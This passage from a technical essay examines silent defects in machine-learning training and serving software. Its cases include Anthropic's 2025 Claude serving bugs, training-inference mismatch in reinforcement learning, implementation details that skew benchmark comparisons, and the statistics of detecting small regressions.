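TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that the researchers had reproduced from two Nvidia libraries, Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine. It also found three new bugs in the latest releases, all of which Nvidia confirmed and two of which it had fixed by the time the paper appeared. In one of the known bugs, a program that divided the table of word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) among GPUs selected the wrong entries. TTrace caught this bug in 54 seconds, while the loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to drift 3 per cent from the correct value.

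A perfect score on known bugs is weak evidence that a tool will catch bugs too small or too rare for anyone to have reported. When Zhou and colleagues tried TTrace on 20 faults from ByteDance's own training runs, it flagged 11. It missed intermittent faults and, as expected of a tool that treats small differences as rounding, very small corruptions. Zhou and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, and they had to adapt TTrace because only 4 of the 20 cases could run on a single GPU, but the misses follow from TTrace's design. TTrace's developers had considered proving the two programs equivalent instead, but judged this infeasible for programs with custom GPU code.

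### How one wrong shard spreads

ByteDance encountered one of its faults while training a model of images and text on about a thousand GPUs. The embedding table was too large for one GPU, so it was split into parts, called shards, across several GPUs. The routine that computed the table's gradient had a race condition, a bug that makes the result depend on which of several simultaneous operations finishes first. The bug caused trouble only with rare patterns of tokens.

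At step 3,080, the race condition corrupted a few numbers in the gradient on one GPU, and the optimizer used them to update that GPU's shard. At step 3,081, the model read the damaged weights, and the error spread to the other GPUs that shared the layer and then to later layers. The loss differed from a correct run's by only 0.00001, or about two parts in a million. By the time the two loss curves had visibly separated, most of the GPUs held wrong numbers. An alarm on the size of the gradient eventually went off, and engineers spent five days changing settings and swapping routines without finding the cause.

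By the engineers' estimate, OpGuard took about 15 minutes to find the race condition, which had been in a PyTorch routine for seven years. The system fixes the random seeds, the order of the data and the order of additions in standard libraries, so that two correct runs should match bit for bit. It then records a short fingerprint of the numbers entering and leaving each main operation, and reports the first place where a suspect run differs from a reference run.

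Zhou and colleagues also tested whether they needed exact agreement. When they required it, OpGuard correctly located all 20 faults. When they removed the controls on randomness and order and allowed differences of up to 0.00001, it located only 10 exactly, and with a limit of 0.001 only 7. Requiring exact agreement raises some false alarms. Engineers who apply OpGuard to a new model or type of machine usually find two to ten harmless differences, for example in unused padding, and have to filter them out.

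A faulty chip of the kind described earlier can cause the same symptoms as the race. Engineers call such errors silent data corruption. In one case at ByteDance, a chip got a single bit wrong and the program sent a token to the wrong group of experts. The error surfaced about 30 operations later as a mismatch in the size of two arrays, and diagnosing it by hand took 14 days. OpGuard has also identified 21 machines that corrupted data during training although they had passed their manufacturers' health checks. In such cases the code is not at fault, and the remedy is to replace the machine.

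### Three bugs in Claude's servers

Companies that serve one model on several kinds of hardware generally cannot expect bit-for-bit identical outputs. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for a statistical standard, that answers be of the same quality on all of them. Three bugs caused it to miss that standard in August and early September 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the bugs in unusual detail.

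The earliest was a routing error that began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version with room for a million tokens of text. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how work was spread among servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, and the share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. The share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and had extended it to its own platforms and Google's by 16 September, but was still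 working on Bedrock.

On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. A feature meant to speed up the servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

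The remaining bug, in the TPU compiler, had a longer history. To choose each token, the program computes a probability for every candidate, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and picks one of these at random. Claude computed the probabilities in the 16-bit format BF16, but the TPU's vector processor natively uses 32 bits, so the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time.

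Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4011 and another 0.4004. The first is higher in 32-bit precision, but both round to 0.4004 in BF16, and which one is picked may then depend on their order in the list. Two operations that should pick the same token as most likely can therefore pick different ones. In Claude, this kind of mismatch sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration.

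Anthropic noticed in December 2024 that this token occasionally vanished at temperature zero, and added a workaround for that case. In August 2025 its engineers traced the problem to the mixed precision. They rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround, which they believed they no longer needed. They deployed the new code on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates).

The workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To save time, the program used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely of them. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same code gave correct results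 on an ordinary processor.

Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It also reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the problem there. Its engineers then found that the exact method was no longer much slower than the approximate one, and adopted the exact method. Anthropic did not publish the share of traffic affected by this bug or by the corrupted output.

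Anthropic had been checking new versions with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as a wrong token, and partly because the scores were noisy. Even if misrouting had ruined every answer it affected in early August, the average score would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points. Users complained, but the bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in routing.

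The company responded by developing more sensitive evaluations, and said it would also run evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. That should help with routing errors, which a test on a correctly configured server cannot detect. Engineers could have used a stricter standard for the compiler bug, because finding the largest numbers in a list has an exact answer apart from ties. They could have compared the fast method with a slow, exact one on the same probabilities, provided they included the batch sizes that triggered the bug.

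### When training and serving disagree

Small differences between two correct programs can ruin a model in reinforcement learning, though they do little harm in ordinary use. To save time, developers usually generate the model's answers with fast serving software and compute the gradients with a separate training program. The method assumes that both programs give each token the same probability because they use the same weights.

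*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a small Qwen model working on a math problem. The serving program generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers", but in the training program the most likely continuation after "states" was a colon and a new line.

Most differences are far smaller, but they add up. The serving program is more likely to pick tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the training program does, so the training program's probabilities for the picked tokens are lower on average. Thinking Machines Lab measured an average gap of about 0.001 in log probability per token in one of its runs. Over a 4,000-token answer that comes to 4, so the training program would typically give the whole answer a probability e^4, or about 55, times lower. The model is then trained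 on answers that the training program would seldom have produced.

The *Diagnosing* paper tested whether a mismatch between the training and serving programs can by itself make training fail. It trained a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on mathematics, using either vLLM, a widely used serving program, or a new one that matched the training program bit for bit. With vLLM, the reward on test problems began to fall after step 280, from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching program, it rose to 0.534. Since nothing else differed between the runs, the mismatch must have caused the collapse.

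One remedy is to correct for the mismatch statistically. The training program multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the two probabilities:

k = p(training) / p(serving)

If the serving program gave a token a probability of 0.01 and the training program gives it 0.02, the ratio is 2 and the token counts double. A few tokens have enormous ratios, so developers usually cap the ratio. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that these extreme ratios are most common in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different experts. The paper proposes a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the training program's probability and λ is a constant, so that the limit is tighter for tokens the model is confident about. On three mixture-of-experts models, this cap gave the best average score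 of the corrections compared.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether correction is enough. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, training collapsed without correction but ran smoothly with it. Zhu and colleagues found that a simple cap delayed the collapse of a mixture-of-experts model by only 20 steps. Combining several corrections prevented the collapse but made each step 35 to 47 per cent slower. The type of model may explain much of the difference in results. Correction also leaves what Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, call the deployment gap. Training improves the model as the training program computes it, but users get the serving program's version.

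Qi and colleagues recommended switching from BF16 to FP16 instead. Both number formats use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for range and FP16 uses more for precision. In FP16, the next number after 1 is about 1.00098, and the earlier sum of 1 and four lots of 0.002 comes to 1.0078 in either order. They found that the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

They then trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, so a sound method should reach nearly 100 per cent. In BF16, the standard method without correction peaked at 73 per cent in one framework and 84 per cent in another, and then collapsed. The only correction that kept BF16 training stable reached 95 per cent. FP16 reached 99 per cent with a simpler method. Qi and colleagues overstate when they call precision the root cause, because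 the two programs still add numbers in different orders and FP16 only makes each error smaller. FP16 also cannot hold numbers above about 65,500, which may cause trouble in very large models. Some developers are moving towards even coarser formats for speed, including the 8-bit one used in *FP8-RL* (2026).

Making both programs add in the same order removes the mismatch but slows them down. Thinking Machines Lab's deterministic routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for a deterministic answer can cut the output of a whole batch by 56 per cent, because every request in the batch has to use the slower routines. *CoRun* (2026) describes a faster method, which pads each batch to a fixed shape so that the server can keep most of its fast routines.

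In November 2026 Zhu and colleagues removed most of that slowdown by making the order of addition irrelevant. Their system, Unimatch, has each GPU compute complete sums where possible, so that GPUs don't have to combine partial sums. Elsewhere it converts the numbers to integers, because adding integers gives the same result in any order. In thousandths, the earlier sum becomes 1000 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2, which is 1008 however the terms are grouped. The training and serving programs agreed exactly on all 16.6 billion tokens of a 300-step run, whereas the unmodified programs disagreed on 88 per cent of tokens. Each step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as usual.

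On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, the Unimatch model scored 36.7 per cent at the end of training. The model trained with unmodified programs reached 34.3 per cent before its collapse and finished at 2.2 per cent. The researchers ran each version only once, with settings under which a collapse had been seen in earlier work, so the result does not establish how often ordinary training fails. The mismatch began to grow 12 to 28 steps before the scores fell, and Qi and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Developers who cannot remove the mismatch can therefore at least use its growth as a warning.

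Exact agreement between training and serving does not show that either program is correct. The matching program in the *Diagnosing* paper used the same model code and routines as the training program. If one of those routines left out a scaling factor, both programs would compute the same wrong probabilities and the measured mismatch would be zero. A team that shares code this way still needs an independently written version for comparison.

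## How engineering practice adds defects

Reasonable shortcuts caused some of the defects described so far, as with BLOOM's last-minute optimizer, and hid others, as with Anthropic's workaround for a vanishing token. Programmers call the later consequences of such shortcuts technical debt, a metaphor that Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. A team saves time by skipping tests or leaving old code in place, but then has more work whenever it has to change the program. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues applied the idea to systems like those they maintained at Google. They accepted that taking on debt can be sensible, but warned that hidden debt grows unnoticed.

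### Technical debt in learned systems

Programmers usually divide software into parts that they can change one at a time. This is hard with a learned model, because training sets each weight to suit all the inputs together. If one input changes, the best weights for the others may change too. Sculley and colleagues called this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and also applied it to learning settings and the choice of data.

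Fixing a defect in one program can cause errors in another that depends on it. Suppose one team's program mistakenly doubles its estimates of customers' incomes, and another team trains a credit model on those estimates. The model learns to give income half the weight it should have, so its decisions are sound. When the first team fixes its program, the credit model starts treating customers as if they earned half as much as they do. Each program now does what its own team intended, but the combination gives wrong results. The credit team can guard against this by keeping a fixed copy of the old estimates until it has retrained the model, though the copy will become out of date.

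When several models are combined, improving one can also make the combined result worse. Suppose three classifiers vote on 100 pictures, each is wrong about 10, and no two are wrong about the same picture. The majority is right every time. A developer then improves one classifier so that it is wrong about only 8 pictures, but one of the other two, which have not changed, also gets all 8 wrong. The majority now makes 8 mistakes.

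A model's owners sometimes don't know who uses its output. A mail team might write its spam scores to a log, where a support team finds them and writes a program to hide any complaint that scores above 0.8. When the mail team retrains its filter, the scores may shift upwards, causing the program to hide far more complaints. The mail team can't warn the support team because it doesn't know the program exists. Sculley and colleagues recommended access controls because engineers under deadline pressure will use whatever signal is easiest to get.

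Glue code is the code that moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. Sculley and colleagues thought that at least 95 per cent of the code in a mature machine learning system might be glue. Engineers also tend to leave old experiments in the main program, each behind a switch. Ten such switches allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody tests them all. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

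Configuration can have more lines than the code itself, yet researchers and engineers often treat it as an afterthought and may not test it. In one example from Sculley and colleagues' paper, a program recorded one input incorrectly from 14 to 17 September, a second input did not exist before 7 October, and a third needed different code before and after 1 November. Somebody has to enter each of these facts by hand, and if they type the wrong date, the model trains on bad data without an error message. Sculley and colleagues wanted teams to review configuration as they review code, and to have programs check basic facts such as the number of inputs.

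Their paper draws on experience at one company and reports no measurements, and its 5 per cent figure is a guess about what might happen. Later evidence supports what they say about configuration, which was a leading cause of the framework bugs that Yu and colleagues classified. In one case, DeepSpeed's installation script was written for machines with a shared file system, so it failed on machines without one.

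Later evidence gives less support to Sculley and colleagues' view of dependencies. They thought data dependencies were harder to manage than code dependencies, because compilers and similar tools can trace code. That contrast is weaker for today's large models, whose developers rely on several layers of other people's software. PyTorch 2.0 renamed a component that controls the learning rate, and Colossal-AI's developers had to add a check for the installed version. Training runs crashed when OpenRLHF, a reinforcement learning library, relied on an attribute that DeepSpeed lacked.

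Crashes are easy to notice, but the message may point to the wrong place. Some DeepSpeed users received warnings from a feature they had switched off. The cause was in the communication between processors, which sent numbers in one 16-bit format as if they were in the other. In Colossal-AI, a machine hit an error but did not report it, and the display still showed everything running normally. Another DeepSpeed bug appeared only with a large model on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs and a terabyte of ordinary memory. When a user with a smaller machine tried to reproduce it, the program hung for an hour without reaching the error.

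Monitoring is also limited. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) describes current AI training as relying on coarse, noisy signals that engineers sample occasionally. Sculley and colleagues had earlier suggested checking whether a model predicts each label about as often as it actually occurs. They found this check surprisingly useful, but acknowledged that a model can pass it by ignoring its inputs and predicting the average.

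### Details that the paper leaves out

A published algorithm is often a small part of the program that produced the paper's results. Reinforcement learning researchers showed this in experiments with simulated robots.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) compared three public implementations of TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the trained program's behaviour. They gave all three the same settings and averaged five runs of each. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the implementations scored 1,939, 834 and 205. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they scored 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828. The third implementation therefore ranked last on HalfCheetah but first on Hopper.

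With differences this large, the choice of codebase can decide which algorithm wins. The TRPO version that scored 205 came from the same OpenAI library as PPO, a newer algorithm that scored 2,201. A researcher who used only that library would conclude that PPO was ten times better. PPO's lead over the original TRPO code is only 262 points, less than the standard error of PPO's average.

Chance can also make one algorithm appear better than another. Henderson and colleagues ran one program ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. A statistical test found a difference between the groups with p = 0.0016, which researchers would normally accept as strong evidence that two algorithms differ. The test covered the whole training curve, whose successive points are not independent, so it probably overstated the difference. Still, five runs were plainly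 too few. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five or fewer seeds, as did their own.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) examined why PPO outperformed TRPO. PPO clips the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving the ratio further doesn't improve the training objective. Many researchers credited this clipping for PPO's success. But the standard code also contained nine other features that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. For example, it rescaled the rewards, lowered the learning rate during training on some tasks, and cut off extreme observations. Engstrom and colleagues tested both algorithms with and without such features, training at least 80 agents for each result.

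| Task | TRPO | TRPO with extra features | PPO without extra features | Standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

On Hopper, standard PPO beat TRPO by 470 points, but PPO without the extra features beat it by only 99. By this measure, the features account for 79 per cent of PPO's advantage on Hopper, 60 per cent on Humanoid and all of it on Walker2d. If the features are added to TRPO instead, they account for 90 per cent of the advantage on Hopper and about half on Walker2d, while on Humanoid TRPO with the features overtakes PPO. No single percentage is therefore right, but in most of these comparisons the features contribute more than the algorithm.

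The Humanoid result is a little unfair to PPO because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of features for TRPO, and gave it one new feature, but kept PPO's standard set. They also tried PPO without clipping, again choosing the best combination of features, and it beat PPO with clipping but without the features on all three tasks. In their acknowledgements, they thank a colleague for finding a bug in their own first versions of PPO and TRPO.

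PPO's programmers added the extra features on purpose, so they are not defects. But anyone who writes PPO from the published description gets a weaker program and may spend weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist. There are many such features. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reports more than 250,000 experiments on choices of this kind. One surprisingly important choice was how the untrained program distributes its first actions.

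Research on language models has the same problem. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques, found that papers gave contradictory advice. GRPO, described earlier, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division changes the wrong answer's value from −0.875 to −2.65. One later paper recommends removing this step because it introduces a bias.

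Researchers also disagree about whether to average the loss within each answer first or to count every token equally. The gradient accumulation error involved much the same choice, but in that case the developers had promised a particular result, whereas here a researcher could intend either formula. A reader cannot tell which one the program uses unless the researcher records it in the paper or the code. Liu and colleagues found that the best choice often depended on the model and the data. In their tests, two simple techniques added to the ordinary PPO loss beat GRPO and a more elaborate method called DAPO.

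### What a better benchmark score shows

Researchers commonly argue that a new algorithm is better than an old one because it scores higher on a benchmark. But the difference between two scores has several possible sources:

score of new − score of old = effect of the algorithm + effect of defects + effect of tuning and unlisted details + chance

The conclusion follows only if the last three terms are small or about equal for both programs. Defects often don't cancel out, even though all programs have them, because researchers look for them unevenly. The inventor of a new method suspects a bug and searches the code when that method does badly, but has less reason to search when the old method does badly, since that is the result they hoped for.

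Developers usually train a language model to reason in two stages, first on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and then with reinforcement learning. Several papers proposed mixing the two stages and reported better scores. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the reported improvement to defects in the software used for the two-stage method.

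The more serious defect was in DeepSpeed, which can save GPU memory by keeping the optimizer in the computer's ordinary memory and copying the gradients there. A change in September 2024 put the copying instruction in a branch of the code that ran only for the first small batch of each step. With eight small batches per step, seven eighths of the examples had no effect on the model. Training still worked to some extent, because the remaining examples were real training data and the Adam optimizer largely compensates for gradients that are too small. The other defect was the averaging error from gradient accumulation, which OpenRLHF still contained.

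Limozin and colleagues repaired the defects separately and trained each version three times. The average score over six benchmarks was 48.3 with both defects. It rose to 49.1 with the averaging repaired, to 53.4 with the optimizer repaired, and to 54.0 with both repaired. Training in verl, a separately written framework, gave a score of 53.8, which is good evidence that the repaired code was right. The mixed methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed defect could lower only the scores of the method they were compared with.

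Unequal tuning did as much damage in another of the papers, which trained the older method with a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size used in the other papers. When Limozin and colleagues used the other papers' settings, the older method's score rose from 48.3 to 53.8, and the new method's lead fell from 7.6 points to 2.1. After reinforcement learning, the older approach averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed method.

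These results refute the published comparisons more than the methods themselves. On tests outside mathematics, one mixed method still led by 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues also reported a lead of 22.2 points on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, but they took the closest rival's score from that rival's own paper, which used a simpler prompt. They could not confirm the software settings behind two of the five methods, and accepted that a mixed stage might help a model that had already been properly fine-tuned.

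Chance affects language models as much as it did the simulated robots. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, note that the AIME 2024 competition has only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. Moving a model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 per cent. They also retested small models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent, but in the retest one of its models scored 28.9 on AIME, against 28.7 for its base model. Of the variants of that base model, only DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0, showed a robust gain across benchmarks.

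Training runs vary as well. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a 5.1-point gain from reinforcement learning that disappeared when the researchers repeated the training with other seeds. The average across seeds was 49.7 per cent, compared with 49.1 without reinforcement learning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of one 35-billion-weight model differed by more than any gain from changing the data or the training recipe.

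The choice of benchmarks can partly reverse a ranking of training configurations. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked nine configurations on six benchmarks, mostly mathematics, and again on a balanced set of twelve that included logic puzzles. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, so a configuration that did well on one set tended to do worse on the other. They also compared eight ways of selecting or weighting a model's answers during training, with twelve runs of each, and none clearly beat treating all answers equally.

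Benchmark scores can still support a claim about algorithms when the difference is large. In the same experiments, plain GRPO improved the untrained model by 7.76 points, about eight times the spread among the selection and weighting methods. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with a simpler method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. The researchers tuned the simpler method and used the same training prompts for both, and GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher. An effect of that size over several runs is hard to attribute to chance.

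A shared codebase does not guarantee a fair comparison, however, because a shared defect can harm one method more than another. The DeepSpeed defect, for example, would affect only methods that accumulate gradients and keep the optimizer in ordinary memory. Limozin and colleagues therefore recommend repeating a comparison in separately written frameworks. Researchers who want to build on the algorithm need to know which part of the program produced the higher score, but someone who only wants to use the better program can be less strict, since a higher score is useful to them whatever its cause.

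### Divided ownership and pressure for speed

No single group was responsible for the whole program that Limozin and colleagues repaired. Different developers maintain DeepSpeed and OpenRLHF, and the researchers who used them were studying something else. At least one later paper took its baseline scores from an earlier one, so the defect affected the work of a team that had never run the faulty code. Repairs spread more slowly than the defect did. Hugging Face corrected and publicised the averaging error in October 2024, but verl's developers did not correct theirs until November 2025. OpenRLHF and another framework, Llama-Factory, still had the error when Limozin and colleagues published in April 2026.

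Sculley and colleagues blamed part of the problem on a strict separation between research and engineering. Researchers hand over a package that engineers treat as a black box and surround with glue code. Sculley and colleagues recommended teams that combine researchers and engineers and reward people for deleting code and making results reproducible as much as for improving accuracy. That advice is harder to follow when the work is spread over several companies and volunteer projects. Five Colossal-AI developers needed about three and a half months to repair one fault that affected several parts of the framework.

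Many of the worst silent defects came from attempts to save time or memory, such as DeepSpeed's copying of gradients and Anthropic's approximate search for the most likely tokens. An optimisation is supposed to make a program faster without changing its answers, so developers may test the speed thoroughly but only lightly check the answers.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026 a series of product changes lowered the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, although the underlying models did not change. On 4 March Anthropic reduced the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking periods made the program appear frozen, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that internal tests had found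 medium effort only slightly worse on most tasks. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April.

On 26 March Anthropic tried to speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour by clearing the model's older reasoning when the user returned. The program should have done this once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn in the session. This made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive", according to the company's report (quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction telling the model to be less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the model write worse code, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

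Only the clearing of old reasoning was a coding error. The lower effort setting worked as Anthropic intended, but the company misjudged what users wanted. The instruction about wordiness is an example of entanglement, since the harm came from its combination with other text in the prompt. No test of the code would have caught the problem, because the code delivered the instruction correctly.

The changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback. At first, neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. The company had run into similar trouble with its three server bugs the previous summer.

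### Code written by AI

AI now lets a small team change a program much faster than before. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust from about 535,000 lines of Zig code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of that work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

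At that speed, nobody can review code in the traditional way. Bun's port covered nearly 49,000 lines a day. A person who read 500 lines an hour for ten hours a day would need 107 days to read the original code once. The GitHub project produced about 7,500 lines a day, which several reviewers might just manage to read if they did little else. The engineers must therefore have relied mainly on tests and other automated checks to find mistakes.

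AI-assisted programming is one reason to expect more unseen defects. If AI makes half as many mistakes per thousand lines as a human programmer, but a team produces four times as much code, the total number of mistakes doubles while the number of people who understand the code stays the same. Silent defects are also small. The DeepSpeed error was one instruction in the wrong branch, and it lasted more than a year in a widely used library that people could read at leisure.

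Tests written by AI may not catch a defect if they repeat the mistake in the code. For example, a model might write code that calculates the average over all tokens by averaging the batch averages, which can give the wrong answer when batches differ in size. If the model then tests the code on two batches of 50 tokens each, the answer is correct and the test passes. A person can make the same mistake, but a team that uses one model for both the code and the tests loses the chance that a second programmer would have thought differently.

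The opposite argument is that AI makes it cheaper to check code. GitHub's AI bill was about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. At that price, a second version of a 20,000-line training library would cost about $3,000, plus the time spent supervising the work. Limozin and colleagues needed a separately written framework to confirm their repairs, and few research groups could previously have afforded to write one for that purpose. AI can also produce large numbers of test cases, slow but simple versions of complicated routines, and machine-checked proofs about some code.

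Line counts and completion dates do not show which effect is larger. A fair measurement would compare failures in the old and new programs over months of similar use, though it would still miss silent failures. The two rewrites are also a favourable case for AI because the old program supplies the expected output for any test, although a port that matches the original exactly also copies its defects.

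New training code has no such original to compare it with. If a developer asks an AI to write a reward function for a new task, the trained model may look reasonable even if the function has a defect. Unseen defects are therefore a greater concern here, unless the team spends some of the time it saved on finding other ways to check the code.

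## Testing programs whose right answer is unknown

To test a program, a programmer runs it on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right ones. This requires a test oracle, a means of telling whether an output is right. Nobody can serve as the oracle for a chess engine's move in a complicated middlegame, because people build engines to find moves they could not find themselves.

In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the right output is too hard in practice. Her examples included programs written to find an unknown answer and programs with too much output to check. Training a model like BLOOM is an example of the second kind. Each step produces 176 billion gradient values, and although each has an exact right value, there are too many to work out by hand.

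Researchers now call this the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. Checking that a program doesn't crash is far from sound, because it accepts every wrong answer the program returns without crashing. Requiring output to match a trusted reference bit for bit is sound if the reference is right, but it is incomplete, because it rejects correct programs that round differently. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete. Of the 694 publications that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 dealt with oracles that come from formal specifications, which AI programs mostly lack, and only 56 dealt with what to do when no automatic oracle is available.

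### Does strong performance show that the code is correct?

Developers often use performance as their oracle. If an engine wins its matches or a model scores well on benchmarks, they conclude that the code is right, reasoning that a defect would have lowered the result. They are assuming that defects lower performance, that the drop is large enough to measure, and that somebody knows how well a correct program would do.

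Some defects improve performance or leave it unchanged. The mistaken ten-pawn bonus in Sunfish made the engine search deeper, and Rustic's developer expected to lose Elo by repairing his transposition table. Stockfish's wrong score labels misled users without changing the benchmark search. The reward code that read Claude's reasoning may have changed what the model wrote before its answers, and testing only the answers would not measure that change.

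The correct score is also usually unknown. The scores for two-stage training had not looked wrong, but they rose by almost six points when Limozin and colleagues fixed the software.

Strong performance rules out some defects. An engine that reversed the sign of its evaluation would lose nearly every game, so a winning engine does not have that defect. But the amount of evidence needed to detect a defect grows quickly as its effect gets smaller.

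### How many questions or games a comparison needs

Suppose a correct program answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and a defect lowers this to 79 per cent. A tester gives each version n different questions, chosen at random. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of

√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.21) / n]

The tester uses the usual 5 per cent significance level, and so calls a difference real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing that threshold, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still. The one-point difference must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, which gives

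n = 2.8² × (0.1600 + 0.1659) / 0.01² ≈ 25,600

That is 25,600 questions for each version. Detecting a drop of a tenth of a point would take about 2.5 million. With only 30 questions per version, as in one year's AIME, the score would have to fall from 80 to about 47 per cent for the test to detect the drop as reliably.

Giving both versions the same questions helps, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Let d be the share of questions that exactly one version gets right. The requirement becomes

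n = 2.8² × (d − 0.01²) / 0.01²

If the defect makes 3 per cent of the answers wrong and happens to correct 2 per cent, d is 0.05 and the tester needs about 3,900 questions. If the two versions' successes are unrelated, d is about 0.33 and pairing does not reduce the number of questions needed. Pairing therefore works well for two serving programs that run the same weights, and less well for two models from separate training runs, which disagree more often. Separate runs also differ by chance, and extra questions do not reduce that difference.

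Chess programmers face the same arithmetic when they play a new version of an engine against the old one. A version that is stronger by D Elo points should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a point. For a difference of 5 points this is 0.5072. If 60 per cent of games are drawn and the others divide about evenly, the standard deviation of one game's score is √(0.4 × 0.25), or 0.32. Detecting the 5 points then takes 2.8² × 0.1 / 0.0072², or about 15,000 games, and detecting a single point takes about 380,000. On these assumptions, the match of 107,006 games that Stockfish's developers played before removing their rule about deep table entries could reliably detect a loss of about two points. Even a longer match would hardly have revealed the later trouble with king and rook against king.

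### Counts with a known answer

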